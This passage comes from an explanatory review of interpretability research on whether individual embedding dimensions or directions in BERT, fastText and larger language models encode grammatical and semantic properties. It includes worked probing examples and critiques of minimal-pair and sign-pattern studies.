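3. To get a probe for a set C, keep only the entries of μ and the rows and columns of Σ that belong to C. For a Gaussian, this gives exactly the distribution of those dimensions on their own.
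4. For a new word, calculate the height of each value's curve at h_C, multiply it by p(v), and divide by the total over all values. The result is the probability of each value.

The third step makes the search practical because it crosses out numbers instead of requiring a new training run. The fit also includes a prior, a mild initial assumption about the means and covariances, because some values have fewer example words than the embedding has dimensions.

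### A worked example with two tenses

Suppose past and present verbs are equally common and have three-dimensional embeddings with the following means and covariances. For simplicity, both tenses have the same covariances, although the actual method estimates them separately for each tense.

| | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | Dimension 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, past | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Mean, present | −1 | 0 | −1 |
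| Covariance with dimension 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Covariance with dimension 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Covariance with dimension 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

For example, a new verb might have the embedding (0.5, −0.5, −1). A probe for dimension 1 alone uses a mean of 1 for past tense, a mean of −1 for present tense, and a variance of 1 for both. At 0.5, the past curve has a height of 0.352 and the present curve has a height of 0.130, so the probability of past tense is 0.352 / (0.352 + 0.130) = 0.73.

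Crossing out the column and row for dimension 2 gives a probe that uses dimensions 1 and 3. The verb's value of −1 in dimension 3 is typical of the present, and the probability of past tense falls to 0.62.

Given its values in dimensions 1 and 2, the verb has a 0.99 probability of being in the past tense. Dimension 2 is useless on its own because its mean is the same in both tenses, but it helps here because it tends to rise and fall with dimension 1 for reasons unrelated to tense. The verb's negative value in dimension 2 suggests that this shared variation has also lowered its value in dimension 1, so a value as high as 0.5 there is stronger evidence for the past tense than it would be without dimension 2.

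If the embeddings really follow these Gaussians, the probes have the following accuracies:

| Dimensions used | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 84 |
| 2 | 50 |
| 3 | 69 |
| 1 and 2 | 95 |
| 1 and 3 | 87 |
| 2 and 3 | 69 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 96 |

All seven probes come from a single fit. A greedy search picks dimension 1 and then dimension 2, although dimension 3 is better than dimension 2 on its own. The best linear probe on all three would have weights of about 5.6, −4.4 and 0.5, so a ranking by weight would also put dimension 2 second. A dimension can therefore rank high for tense even if its values don't differ between the tenses. It would be a mistake to call it a "tense dimension", though removing it would make the probe worse.

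### Results for fastText and BERT

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues compared fastText embeddings with the final hidden states of multilingual BERT across their 36 languages. FastText produces static word vectors and also uses fragments of each word's spelling. For each grammatical attribute, they selected 50 dimensions and measured the mutual information between them and the attribute as a share of the attribute's entropy. A value of 1 would mean that the dimensions fully determine the attribute.

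Grammatical information was more concentrated in fastText than in BERT. The best two fastText dimensions provided an average of 0.306, about twice as much as BERT's best two. The gap shrank to 0.053 at 50 dimensions. For a typical attribute, adding more dimensions brought little improvement after about 10 in fastText and about 35 in BERT. The best two dimensions separated English past from present tense more clearly in fastText than in BERT.

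In the Indic languages, however, BERT's best two dimensions held more grammatical information than fastText's. With 50 dimensions, fastText did better on most attributes, but BERT did better on animacy, gender and number. The search left out any value with fewer than 100 different words in the training, validation or test data, such as the Spanish future tense, so the figure of 35 dimensions is an average for common forms.

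The method's main weakness is its Gaussian assumption, since the values in a real dimension need not follow a bell curve. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues found two fastText dimensions that distinguish singular from plural in Portuguese but whose values do not follow one, and the search did not favour them. For some attributes, the estimated information even fell as the search added dimensions, which true mutual information cannot do. They therefore reported the highest estimate among the sets tried so far, which is still a lower bound.

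### Separating the ranking from the probe

A probe could score well on the top 50 dimensions because the ranking is good or because the probe is good. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) separated these effects by testing each probe with each ranking, across 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer in multilingual BERT.

In some cases, the Gaussian probe did better with random dimensions, or even the worst-ranked ones, than the linear probe did with its best-ranked ones. This was partly due to memorisation, as the Gaussian probe had lower selectivity once the sets of dimensions were large enough. In other cases, the Gaussian probe fitted the data so badly that it did worse than always guessing the most common value.

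When Antverg and Belinkov compared rankings using the same probe, the Gaussian ranking was best for small sets of dimensions and the weight-based ranking was best for large ones. With few dimensions, even the linear probe did better with the Gaussian ranking than with its own. This fits the worked example, where the result depends on how well dimensions work together. A greedy search checks every option for the first dimension but a shrinking fraction of the possible sets as it adds more, which may explain why the Gaussian ranking falls behind for large sets.

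They also ranked dimensions without a probe. They calculated the mean embedding for each value of an attribute and ranked the dimensions by how far apart the means were. This was usually the weakest of the three rankings for probing, but it did best when they tested which dimensions the model uses.

The three rankings only partly agreed. Their top 100 dimensions always shared more than the one or two expected by chance, but the Gaussian ranking usually differed most from the others. A claim that a dimension encodes gender is therefore safer when several methods select that dimension.

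### Do languages share the same dimensions?

In *Same Neurons, Different Languages*, Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues (2022) examined whether multilingual models store a grammatical property, such as plural marking, in the same dimensions for different languages, such as Spanish and Russian. They compared 43 languages and 14 grammatical categories using a latent-variable probe, which can score any set of dimensions without assuming that embeddings follow a Gaussian distribution.

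The "latent variable" is the set of dimensions itself. The probe treats it as unknown and averages its predictions over all possible sets:

p(v | h) = Σ_C p(v | h, C) p(C).

With 768 dimensions this sum has 2⁷⁶⁸ terms, so training uses randomly sampled sets of dimensions. Each sample includes each dimension independently, with a probability specific to that dimension. A linear probe then predicts the property from the included dimensions. Training adjusts the probe's weights and the inclusion probabilities to make the correct answer more likely, with a bonus for keeping the sampled sets varied. The trained weights work for many different sets, so a greedy search can compare sets without retraining the probe.

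Stańczak and colleagues also guarded against memorisation by keeping all forms of a word, such as "walk" and "walked", in the same set, either training or test. They then selected the 50 most informative dimensions for each category in each language from the last layer of multilingual BERT and of two versions of XLM-R, another multilingual transformer.

On average, two languages shared about 10 of these 50 dimensions (20 per cent). Two random sets of 50 from 768 would share about three. The table shows the percentage of language pairs whose overlap was larger than chance could plausibly explain, after correcting for the large number of comparisons.

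| Category | Language pairs | Multilingual BERT | XLM-R-base | XLM-R-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 666 | 40 | 51 | 74 |
| Part of speech | 861 | 4 | 27 | 70 |
| Gender | 378 | 15 | 32 | 19 |
| Tense | 325 | 8 | 23 | 12 |
| Case | 300 | 10 | 18 | 17 |
| Mood | 105 | 0 | 7 | 5 |

Languages thus often share dimensions for number but rarely for mood. Most categories with many possible values, such as case, had less overlap. Languages from the same branch of a family shared more dimensions than unrelated ones, and languages with more training data also shared more.

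Stańczak and colleagues conclude that larger models share fewer dimensions across languages, perhaps because a small model has to reuse its limited space. The raw percentages support this, but the significance results are less clear. For number and part of speech, XLM-R-large has more language pairs with statistically significant overlap than the other models. It has 1,024 dimensions, so a given overlap is less likely to arise by chance than in a smaller model.

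The ranking method affects these figures considerably. Using the differences between means, Antverg and Belinkov found that Spanish and French shared 70 of their top 100 dimensions for number, where chance would give 13. With the Gaussian ranking, languages rarely shared so many. A search for the best set may understate sharing, because once it has selected one of several similar dimensions, adding the others improves the set little, and it may select a different one in each language. Comparing means avoids this problem but favours dimensions with a wide range, which may be the same ones in every language.

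### Larger models

Nobody appears to have repeated the Gaussian or latent-variable search on models with billions of parameters. Li and Subramani probed models with up to 8 billion parameters for inflection, but did not rank dimensions. Recent studies of single dimensions in larger models use simpler rankings and mostly examine where a model encodes that a sentence is ungrammatical, rather than where it encodes a grammatical property.

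In the closest successor, *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues studied seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters, using pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail. For each of 67 English constructions, they used a t-test to compare the absolute value of every hidden-state dimension in every layer between the correct and incorrect sentences, and kept the 1 per cent with the strongest difference. In the Gemma model, that is 870 of 87,040 dimensions. Testing each dimension separately would miss one that is informative only in combination with others, like dimension 2 in the worked example.

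The selection was stable. When the team split the sentences for a construction in half and selected dimensions from each half, 63 to 95 per cent of the dimensions were the same. Random labels on correct sentences gave an overlap of only 1 per cent, so the stability is not just due to outlier dimensions being selected every time.

Different kinds of agreement, such as between subject and verb or between determiner and noun, shared 15 to 23 per cent of their dimensions, while agreement and other constructions shared 6 to 8 per cent. Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that agreement is a real category for these models, but one of their controls weakens this conclusion. For this control, they selected dimensions that respond when a noun or verb is replaced by another that fits the grammar, and these overlapped with the agreement dimensions by 13 per cent. That is close to the overlap between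 kinds of agreement and higher than the overlap between agreement and other constructions, so some of the shared dimensions may respond to any change of word.

The cross-language pattern from 2022 also appeared in Gemma. For subject-verb agreement, Czech and Serbo-Croatian shared 72 per cent of the selected dimensions, while Tamil and Breton shared none. Across 57 languages, those with more similar syntax had more overlap. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) finds that this link depends heavily on when the second language enters training, with later exposure leaving fewer shared units.

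Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, returned to ranking dimensions by their probe weights. They trained a probe to tell normal sentences from scrambled ones in models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, using a penalty that sets nearly all weights to zero. About 10 dimensions, chosen from all layers combined, were enough for a probe to work well on a standard grammar test. Random sets of the same size also did fairly well, though they trailed the selected sets most when the sets were smallest. So a few dimensions in these models seem especially informative about grammaticality, and almost all the others seem to carry weaker traces of it.

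Other recent work studies a different property or unit. *Do LLMs differentiate linguistic traits internally?* (2026) ranks the dimensions of two models with about a billion parameters by how much they differ between idiomatic and literal sentences, using Cohen's d (the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation). *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) links parts of speech to MLP neurons, rather than embedding dimensions, in the 8-billion-parameter model Llama 3.

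Research on grammar in large models has also moved from dimensions to directions. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) represents each tense and aspect as a direction in the hidden state. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to find directions for number, gender and tense in two 8-billion-parameter models. Many of these directions were shared by several languages. When only the shared directions were removed, the accuracy of classifiers for the grammatical concepts fell almost to chance in every language tested.

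## What do pairs of nearly identical sentences reveal about single dimensions?

"The river flows swiftly" and "The river flowed swiftly" differ in tense and almost nothing else. Linguists call such sentences a minimal pair. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), which compares true sentences with false ones, explains that such pairs are useful because subtracting one hidden state from the other cancels the topic and wording the sentences share. If a dimension changes in the same way across hundreds of pairs, it responds to tense or to something that goes with tense.

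In *Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings*, Karwa and Singh (2025) used pairs of nearly identical sentences to look for dimensions that encode nine linguistic properties. They studied BERT, GPT-2 and MPNet, three small transformers released between 2018 and 2020.

### The sentence pairs

Their dataset, LDSP-10, has 1,000 pairs for each property and a control group of pairs of unrelated sentences.

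| Property | First sentence | Second sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | The project is successful. | The project is not successful. |
| Polarity | She passed the exam. | She failed the exam. |
| Tense | The river flows swiftly. | The river flowed swiftly. |
| Definiteness | The bird flew away. | A bird flew away. |
| Factuality | The car is red. | The car could be red. |
| Intensifier | The task is easy. | The task is surprisingly easy. |
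| Quantity | I ate two cookies. | I ate several cookies. |
| Voice | The team won the game. | The game was won by the team. |
| Synonym | The music was calming. | The music was soothing. |

Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote the pairs in batches of 100 from a description of the property and a few examples. The prompt specified a fixed order within each pair, such as the plain sentence before the negated one, because the analysis treats first and second sentences as two classes to tell apart. Karwa and Singh checked a sample by hand and found that more than 99 per cent of the pairs were in the right order and differed only minimally. They also report that simple, repetitive sentences were hard to avoid.

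Each sentence embedding was the average of the final-layer hidden states of the sentence's tokens, so the findings apply to mean-pooled text embeddings, not to the hidden state of any single word.

### Three measures and one score

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test measures how consistently a dimension's value shifts between the two sentences of a pair. Suppose that in five pairs, the first sentence's value minus the second's is −0.30, −0.10, −0.25, 0.05 and −0.20. The test ranks the differences by size, ignoring the sign, and adds up the ranks of the positive ones. The only positive difference is the smallest, so the sum is 1. If the property had no effect, the sum would average 7.5, and a sum at least this far from the average would occur with probability p = 0.125.

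With 1,000 pairs, even a slight shift gives a very small p-value. Suppose the average shift is a quarter of the dimension's standard deviation, and the differences within pairs vary about as much as the values themselves. Then the p-value is far below one in a billion, yet a classifier that sees one sentence at a time would be right only about 55 per cent of the time.

The second measure is the mutual information between a dimension's value and whether a sentence comes first or second in its pair. Karwa and Singh sorted each dimension's values into ten bins holding equal numbers of sentences. Half of the sentences come second, so a dimension can provide at most 1 bit. For example, if 80 per cent of the sentences in five bins are negated and 20 per cent in the other five, the dimension provides 0.28 bits.

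Recursive feature elimination, the third measure, starts with a linear probe trained on all the dimensions. It repeatedly discards the dimensions with the smallest weights and retrains the probe until 20 dimensions remain. Each remaining dimension's score is the absolute value of its final weight, and the discarded dimensions score 0. The method therefore shares the weaknesses of other rankings based on a probe's weights.

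The Embedding Dimension Importance (EDI) score combines the three:

EDI = 0.6P + 0.2M + 0.2R.

P comes from the Wilcoxon test's −log p, M from the mutual information and R from the probe's weight. Each is rescaled so that the lowest dimension scores 0 and the highest scores 1. Karwa and Singh gave the Wilcoxon test the most weight because it was a strong predictor of importance in their trials.

In an invented example, −log p runs from 0 to 200 across the dimensions, mutual information from 0 to 0.4 bits, and the probe's weights from 0 to 2. A dimension with values of 150, 0.28 and 1 has P = 0.75, M = 0.7 and R = 0.5. Its score is 0.45 + 0.14 + 0.10 = 0.69. If the elimination step had dropped the dimension, its score would be 0.59.

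### Results for BERT

Dimension 544 had the highest score for negation, 0.9987, and its values tended to be higher in negated sentences. Dimension 180 had a perfect score of 1.0 for definiteness. No dimension shifted significantly between the first and second sentences of the synonym pairs.

Karwa and Singh then trained probes to classify each sentence as the first or second of its pair. They added dimensions in order of EDI score until the probe reached 95 per cent of the accuracy of a probe that used all 768 dimensions. They also tested the 100 lowest-ranked dimensions and the top 25 for each of the other properties. The last column of the table gives the best result from another property's top 25 and names that property.

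| Property | Accuracy, all dimensions (%) | Top dimensions needed | Accuracy, lowest 100 (%) | Accuracy, 25 borrowed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 99.8 | 4 | 59.8 | 96.5 (tense) |
| Polarity | 97.8 | 8 | 55.8 | 89.5 (negation) |
| Quantity | 100 | 9 | 64.3 | 90.3 (intensifier) |
| Negation | 99.3 | 11 | 58.0 | 91.0 (tense) |
| Tense | 99.8 | 11 | 46.3 | 91.5 (control) |
| Intensifier | 99.3 | 19 | 51.5 | 85.5 (quantity) |
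| Definiteness | 94.5 | 25 | 54.3 | 84.3 (intensifier) |
| Voice | 100 | 30 | 52.0 | 84.0 (definiteness) |
| Synonym | 74.0 | 392 | 46.3 | 61.8 (quantity) |

For most properties, a few dozen dimensions or fewer are enough for a probe to do nearly as well as it does with the whole vector, and with the 100 lowest-ranked dimensions it does little better than guessing. Karwa and Singh conclude that information about each property is concentrated in a small set of dimensions, and that the EDI score finds the dimensions specific to that property.

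### What a high score means

A score near 1 is weaker evidence than it looks, because it only compares a dimension with the other dimensions for the same property. In the control group of unrelated sentences, all dimensions had the same Wilcoxon result, so that term could not distinguish between them, and the other two terms could contribute at most 0.4. The top dimension still scored 0.3683, which is 92 per cent of that maximum, presumably because the rescaling stretched chance differences to the full range.

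Scores for different properties are therefore not comparable. The top synonym dimension scored 0.8751, almost as much as the top intensifier dimension (0.8911), even though a probe can identify intensifiers almost perfectly and synonyms much less accurately. Dimension 180 has a perfect score for definiteness because it ranked first on all three measures, but it took the top 25 dimensions together to reach about 90 per cent accuracy in telling whether a sentence has "the" or "a".

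The formula also limits how many dimensions can score highly. Any dimension that the elimination step drops has R = 0, so it can score at most 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. Karwa and Singh use 0.8 as the threshold for the most relevant dimensions, and count 13 at or above it for negation, 18 for tense and more than 20 for polarity. Even if hundreds of dimensions carry a property, the number scoring above 0.8 can't exceed the number that the elimination step keeps. The paper gives that number as 20 in the main text and 25 in a figure caption. The caption is probably right, at least for polarity, because more than 20 dimensions couldn't score above 0.8 if the step kept only 20.

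The synonym result is weak evidence of how BERT encodes synonyms. Karwa and Singh acknowledge that "calming" and "soothing" could appear in either order, so there is no meaningful difference between "first" and "second" for a probe to learn. Oddly, the probe was still right 74 per cent of the time. Gemini may have tended to write the more common word first, or the same synonyms may have recurred in the same order in the training and test data. Either pattern could also have raised the scores for other properties.

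### Are the dimensions specific to one property?

The dimensions selected for negation also work well on polarity, which suggests that they are not very specific. Karwa and Singh attribute this to the similarity in meaning between "not" and antonyms such as "failed". But the two properties share only one of their top ten dimensions, dimension 96, so information about polarity must also exist outside its own top ten.

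The result for tense is harder to explain by similarity in meaning. The borrowed set that predicted tense best came from the control group, where the ranking reflects chance. Its 25 more or less arbitrary dimensions reached 91.5 per cent, while the top 11 for tense reached about 95. The ranking finds a smaller set, but information about tense is spread widely enough that an arbitrary set can predict it almost as well. *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (2023) similarly reports that many random subsets of a layer work as well as the whole layer once they are large enough.

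The test of the lowest-ranked dimensions supports the ranking, though perhaps less than it seems to. Some accuracies, such as 35.8 per cent for synonyms in GPT-2 and 38.8 per cent for voice in MPNet, are too far below 50 per cent to be due to chance. A likely cause is that some pairs had one sentence in the training data and the other in the test data. A probe that has learned to label one sentence "first" will tend to give the other, nearly identical sentence the same label, which is wrong. This would lower the accuracy of weak dimensions and make them appear to encode less information than they do.

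Karwa and Singh describe the results for GPT-2 and MPNet as similar to BERT's, but the number of top dimensions needed varies enormously.

| Property | BERT | GPT-2 | MPNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 4 | 1 | 16 |
| Polarity | 8 | 28 | 6 |
| Quantity | 9 | 8 | 20 |
| Negation | 11 | 6 | 26 |
| Tense | 11 | 76 | 17 |
| Intensifier | 19 | 4 | 347 |
| Definiteness | 25 | 1 | 1 |
| Voice | 30 | 1 | 263 |
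| Synonym | 392 | 26 | 7 |

In GPT-2, a single dimension was enough for three properties. Dimensions chosen for other properties did almost as well on these three, with negation dimensions reaching 99.8 per cent on factuality and intensifier dimensions 99 per cent on voice. Sentence length may be one reason. Nastase and Merlo (2025), in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, write that single dimensions may hold shallow information such as length, but do not correspond to features such as phrase type. Judging by the examples, the second sentence in a pair is longer for voice, factuality, intensifiers and negation. In GPT-2, voice and factuality needed 1 dimension each, intensifiers 4 and negation 6. Quantity, synonyms, polarity and tense, which don't change the number of words, needed 8 to 76. Definiteness does not fit this pattern, and neither do the results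 for BERT and MPNet, so length is at best part of the explanation.

### Negation, or the word "not"?

Every negated sentence in LDSP-10 is supposed to contain the word "not", and its partner is supposed to omit it. A dimension that only detects this word would therefore score as highly as one that represents the reversal of meaning.

Mean pooling makes the problem worse. Suppose a sentence has n tokens whose average in some dimension is m, and "not" has the value h there. Even if the other tokens stay exactly as they were, the new average is

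m + (h − m)/(n + 1).

If six tokens average 0.1 and "not" has a value of 1.5, adding "not" raises the average to 0.3. This would happen in every pair, so the Wilcoxon test would show a highly significant shift even if the model had not processed the negation. Similarly, dimension 180 may respond to the words "the" and "a" rather than to whether the listener can tell which bird is meant.

One way to separate the two is to insert a different small word for comparison. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri, 2026) added either "not" or an article to Dutch and English sentences and measured how similar each new sentence was to the original. A Dutch version of BERT separated the two kinds of change well on short descriptions of skills. With fastText, the negated sentences stayed closer to the original than those with an extra article. A sentence-embedding version of MPNet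 also separated them poorly, and Keuren and colleagues conclude that it reacts strongly to any change in the tokens' positions. The study compared whole vectors, and many of its sentences were ungrammatical, but the same check would work for single dimensions, where a negation dimension should change more when "not" is added than when "the" is added.

A model can also respond to "not" without handling it correctly. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave six open models prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a …". Adding the negation shifted the models' predictions towards the right answer in 95 to 98 per cent of cases, but the models ranked the right answer above the wrong one on only 45 to 58 per cent of the negated prompts.

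### Stronger designs

A stronger version of the experiment would compare the top dimensions with many random sets of the same size. The borrowed dimensions are only a partial substitute, because there were always 25 of them, however few top dimensions the property needed. A stronger version would also keep each pair together when splitting the data, and use different words for training and testing.

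Varying the wording would show whether a dimension tracks the property or one way of expressing it. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026), a study of models that match text with images, finds that the signal depends on the phrase, with alignment scores of 0.65 for "not", 0.59 for "without" and 0.53 for "no". *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) takes the opposite approach to minimal pairs, using about 2,000 pairs of sentences that have the same sequence of parts of speech but different meanings.

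*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) tested how well a ranking of single dimensions carries over to new wording. Cao scored each dimension by how much more it adds to a sentence's similarity with a paraphrase than with a negated copy, then gave high-scoring dimensions more weight. Across eight text embedding models, average accuracy at picking the paraphrase over the negated copy rose from 77.3 to 81.9 per cent, while the correlation with human similarity ratings fell by about one point.

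On a harder benchmark that combines negation with antonyms, the same weights raised accuracy only from 58.6 to 61.0 per cent. Weights learned from 200 of the benchmark's own examples raised it from 59.2 to 73.7 per cent. The dimensions that help seem to depend heavily on how the training sentences express negation. Cao did not compare these weights with random ones, so some of the gain could come from reweighting of any kind.

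Ablating the high-scoring dimensions would show whether anything depends on them. Karwa and Singh leave this to future work and suggest replacing each dimension's values with their average. To learn whether BERT itself relies on dimension 544, one would have to change it in the hidden states while the model is running, not in the finished text embedding.

Few studies of this kind have examined newer models. *Do LLMs differentiate linguistic traits internally?* compared only 20 idiomatic sentences with 20 literal ones, did not match them in pairs, and included no ablation. The largest average difference in one of its models, Gemma-3-1B, was 1.24 standard deviations. With so few sentences and 1,152 dimensions, chance alone could produce a largest difference of about 1.1 standard deviations in a single layer. Averaging over layers makes a chance difference of that size less likely, by an amount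 that depends on how similar the layers are.

Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) came closest to the full design in their study of negation, *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*. They used minimal pairs in English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese, with different verbs and adjectives for training and testing, and tested six models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. In most cases they measured the hidden state at the negated word, such as "finish" in "will not finish", rather than an average that includes "not". They then calculated the mean difference between negated and plain sentences and added it to or subtracted it from the hidden states while the model translated a sentence.

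For English sentences, adding the difference produced a negated translation in 87 to 99 per cent of cases, and subtracting it removed the negation in 77 to 95 per cent. Random directions usually had no effect. The method also worked on longer, more natural sentences, though less reliably in the Llama model. In 44 cases, a model had translated a negated Chinese sentence with a word such as "unwilling" instead of "not", and subtracting the difference reversed the meaning in 68 per cent of them. This is much better evidence that the models represent negation itself. But the mean difference can involve every dimension, and Nguyen and colleagues did not test whether changing a single dimension would have the same effect.

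## Does meaning sit in single dimensions or in directions across many?

Many interpretability researchers would expect negation to lie along a direction, like the one Nguyen and colleagues used, rather than in a single dimension. They think models store features along directions that combine many dimensions, so a single dimension usually responds to a mixture of things. In 2026, several researchers challenged that view, some for hidden-state dimensions and others for MLP neurons.

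### Superposition

A dimension or MLP neuron is polysemantic when it responds to several things that seem unrelated. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) recalls the best-known case, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are almost at right angles to each other.

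Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates the idea with five concepts in two neurons. In the version below, the five directions are spaced 72 degrees apart.

| Concept | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 0 |
| apple | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| heart | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| eye | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| boat | 0.31 | −0.95 |

Neither dimension is dedicated to a single concept, but the model can still tell the concepts apart by taking the dot product of its current vector with each concept's direction. If only "dog" is active, the results are 1 for "dog", 0.31 each for "apple" and "boat", and −0.81 each for the other two. Subtracting 0.31 from each result and setting negative values to zero leaves 0.69 for "dog" and 0 for the others.

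The scheme fails when "dog" and "heart" are active together. Their vectors add up to (0.19, 0.59), which points in the same direction as "apple", so the same calculation gives 0.31 for "apple" and zero for "dog" and "heart". Superposition therefore works only when features are sparse, meaning that they are rarely active at the same time.

Features that share dimensions interfere much less when there are more dimensions. Two random directions in a space of 2,560 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 in magnitude, so the space can fit many more than 2,560 directions with little overlap. If k other features are active with a strength of 1, their combined interference with the reading of any one feature is typically about √(k/2,560), which is 0.14 for 50 active features and 0.62 for 1,000.

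Small networks trained on artificial data use superposition. *Bag of Dims* (Nalagatla, 2026) trained several to compress many sparse features into a few dimensions and then reconstruct them. One network with 20 dimensions represented 24 of its 100 features.

However, a polysemantic unit does not prove superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists other possible causes, including features at right angles to each other but not aligned with the axes. The rotated mouse and elephant from the first section are an example. That space has two dimensions for two features, so superposition isn't needed, but each dimension still responds to a mixture of size and life.

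### Reading categories from signs

Nalagatla argues that researchers don't need to look for special directions in hidden states, because the ordinary dimensions are enough. On this account, the sign of a dimension carries content and its magnitude carries confidence. A feature is a set of dimensions with a typical pattern of signs. Finding one takes five steps:

1. Give the model every token in its vocabulary, one at a time and without context, and save the hidden state after a chosen layer. For the model Qwen 3.5-4B, this produces about 248,000 vectors of 2,560 numbers.
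2. Choose 50 tokens that belong to a category, such as animals.
3. For each dimension, calculate p, the share of the 50 tokens with a positive value, and q, the same share for the whole vocabulary. The dimension's score is (1 + |p − q|)/2.
4. Keep the dimensions that score at least 0.75. For each, record the sign that is more common among the 50 tokens than in the vocabulary.
5. Score any other token by the share of the kept dimensions in which it has the recorded sign.

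The score in step 3 is an AUC, the probability that a random member of the category ranks above a random non-member, with ties counting as half. Chance level is 0.5. If 90 per cent of the animal tokens and 40 per cent of the vocabulary are positive in some dimension, its AUC is 0.75 and it just qualifies. In step 5, a token with the signs (+, −, −, +) matches the recorded pattern (+, +, −, +) in three of four dimensions, so it scores 0.75.

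Nalagatla chose tokens by hand for 175 categories, including emotions, professions, metals and programming terms. A second experiment used no labels and started from 1,500 random tokens. For each one, Nalagatla found the 20 tokens with the most similar signs and kept the dimensions in which all 20 had the same sign.

| Model | Dimensions | Best single dimension (AUC) | Sign pattern (AUC) | Dimensions per unlabelled feature |
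|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 2,560 | 0.801 | 0.980 | 897 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 2,560 | 0.772 | 0.975 | 609 |
| Mistral 7B | 4,096 | 0.844 | 0.993 | 1,488 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5,120 | 0.792 | 0.978 | 2,826 |

These categories reflect real structure that the models learned. For random sets of 50 tokens, the best dimension almost never scored above 0.69, and models with untrained weights averaged only 0.60 to 0.68 on the real categories.

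The patterns also work on ordinary text, though less well. Their average AUC on tokens in 200 passages was 0.72 to 0.86 in the three smaller models. Nalagatla then tested 77 ambiguous words, such as "train", in pairs of sentences. In the smaller models, the pattern for a category, such as vehicles, scored the word higher where it had that meaning in 77 to 80 per cent of cases. In Qwen3-32B the figure was about 60 per cent, not far from chance.

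Signs also preserve much of the information used to predict the next token. When Nalagatla set every magnitude in the final hidden state to 1, the model's original top-ranked token stayed first for 38 to 63 per cent of prompts and in the top five for 60 to 93 per cent. Using only the signs of the 800 dimensions with the largest magnitudes raised both figures in every model, which fits the idea that magnitude reflects confidence.

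### Why a sign pattern is still a direction

The gap between 0.80 and 0.98 in the table already suggests that the category is in the pattern, because even the best single dimension is a poor detector. And the pattern is a direction. Let s be the list of a token's signs, written as 1 and −1, and let π contain the recorded sign for each of the k kept dimensions and 0 for all the others. The share of agreements is then

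½ + (π · s)/2k.

This is a dot product with a fixed vector, as in a linear probe. Unlike an ordinary probe, it gives every kept dimension the same weight and discards the magnitudes. Nalagatla has found a way to obtain a useful direction without training, but because the rule combines many dimensions, it can't show that any one of them has a meaning of its own.

For Gemma, it is unclear even how many dimensions were combined. On average, only 1.7 dimensions per category reach the 0.75 threshold. If dimensions are nearly independent, as Nalagatla maintains, two with an AUC of 0.77 each could together reach about 0.89 at best, well short of the reported 0.975. The patterns that produced that figure presumably included many more dimensions than the stated threshold allows. In a separate test on Gemma, the patterns had about 200 dimensions.

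Nalagatla's main argument against learned directions is that a trained linear probe raised the AUC by only 0.018, from 0.9814 to 0.9997. This is a bigger improvement than it sounds, because the scale stops at 1. With 248,000 tokens in the vocabulary, an AUC of 0.9814 means that about 4,600 other tokens outrank the average animal token. At 0.9997, only about 75 do. (Some of these will be animal words outside the chosen 50, which the method counts as non-members.)

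The probe's weights had the same sign as the recorded pattern in 99.9 per cent of the informative dimensions, so giving each dimension an equal vote approximates the learned direction well. A nonlinear probe did no better than the linear one, which shows that the categories are linearly readable, as they would be after any rotation of the space. Because a linear probe also combines dimensions, this result doesn't support Nalagatla's conclusion that combinations of dimensions add nothing.

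The signs of the coordinates would also carry content after a rotation. If two vectors are θ degrees apart, the probability that they have the same sign along a random direction is 1 − θ/180. After a random rotation, two hidden states 60 degrees apart would have the same sign in about two thirds of their coordinates, and two at right angles in about half. With thousands of coordinates, that difference is easy to detect. Showing that the model's own axes matter would require repeating the whole procedure on rotated hidden states and finding that it works less well. Nalagatla's controls include random tokens and untrained models, but not rotated hidden states.

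The unlabelled features are the clearest sign that individual dimensions are mixed. In Qwen 3.5-4B, each feature uses about 897 of the 2,560 dimensions, so the average dimension belongs to roughly 525 of the 1,500 features. If dimension 847 is positive, you can tell very little from that about which of them is present.

The dimensions selected for a category also change from layer to layer. Nalagatla compared the sets selected for the same category at non-adjacent layers, dividing the number of dimensions in both sets by the number in at least one. The average was 0.042, about what chance would produce, so a list of what each dimension encodes would have to be made separately for each layer.

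### Are the dimensions independent?

Nalagatla describes dimensions as independent channels because knowing the sign of one barely helps predict the sign of another. The mutual information between the signs of two random dimensions, which can be at most 1 bit, averaged 0.001 to 0.005 bits for isolated tokens and less in running text.

Dimensions can depend strongly on each other as a group even when the dependence between each pair is low. Suppose two dimensions are independent and a third is positive exactly when the first two have the same sign. Every pair shares zero bits of information, but the signs of any two determine the sign of the third.

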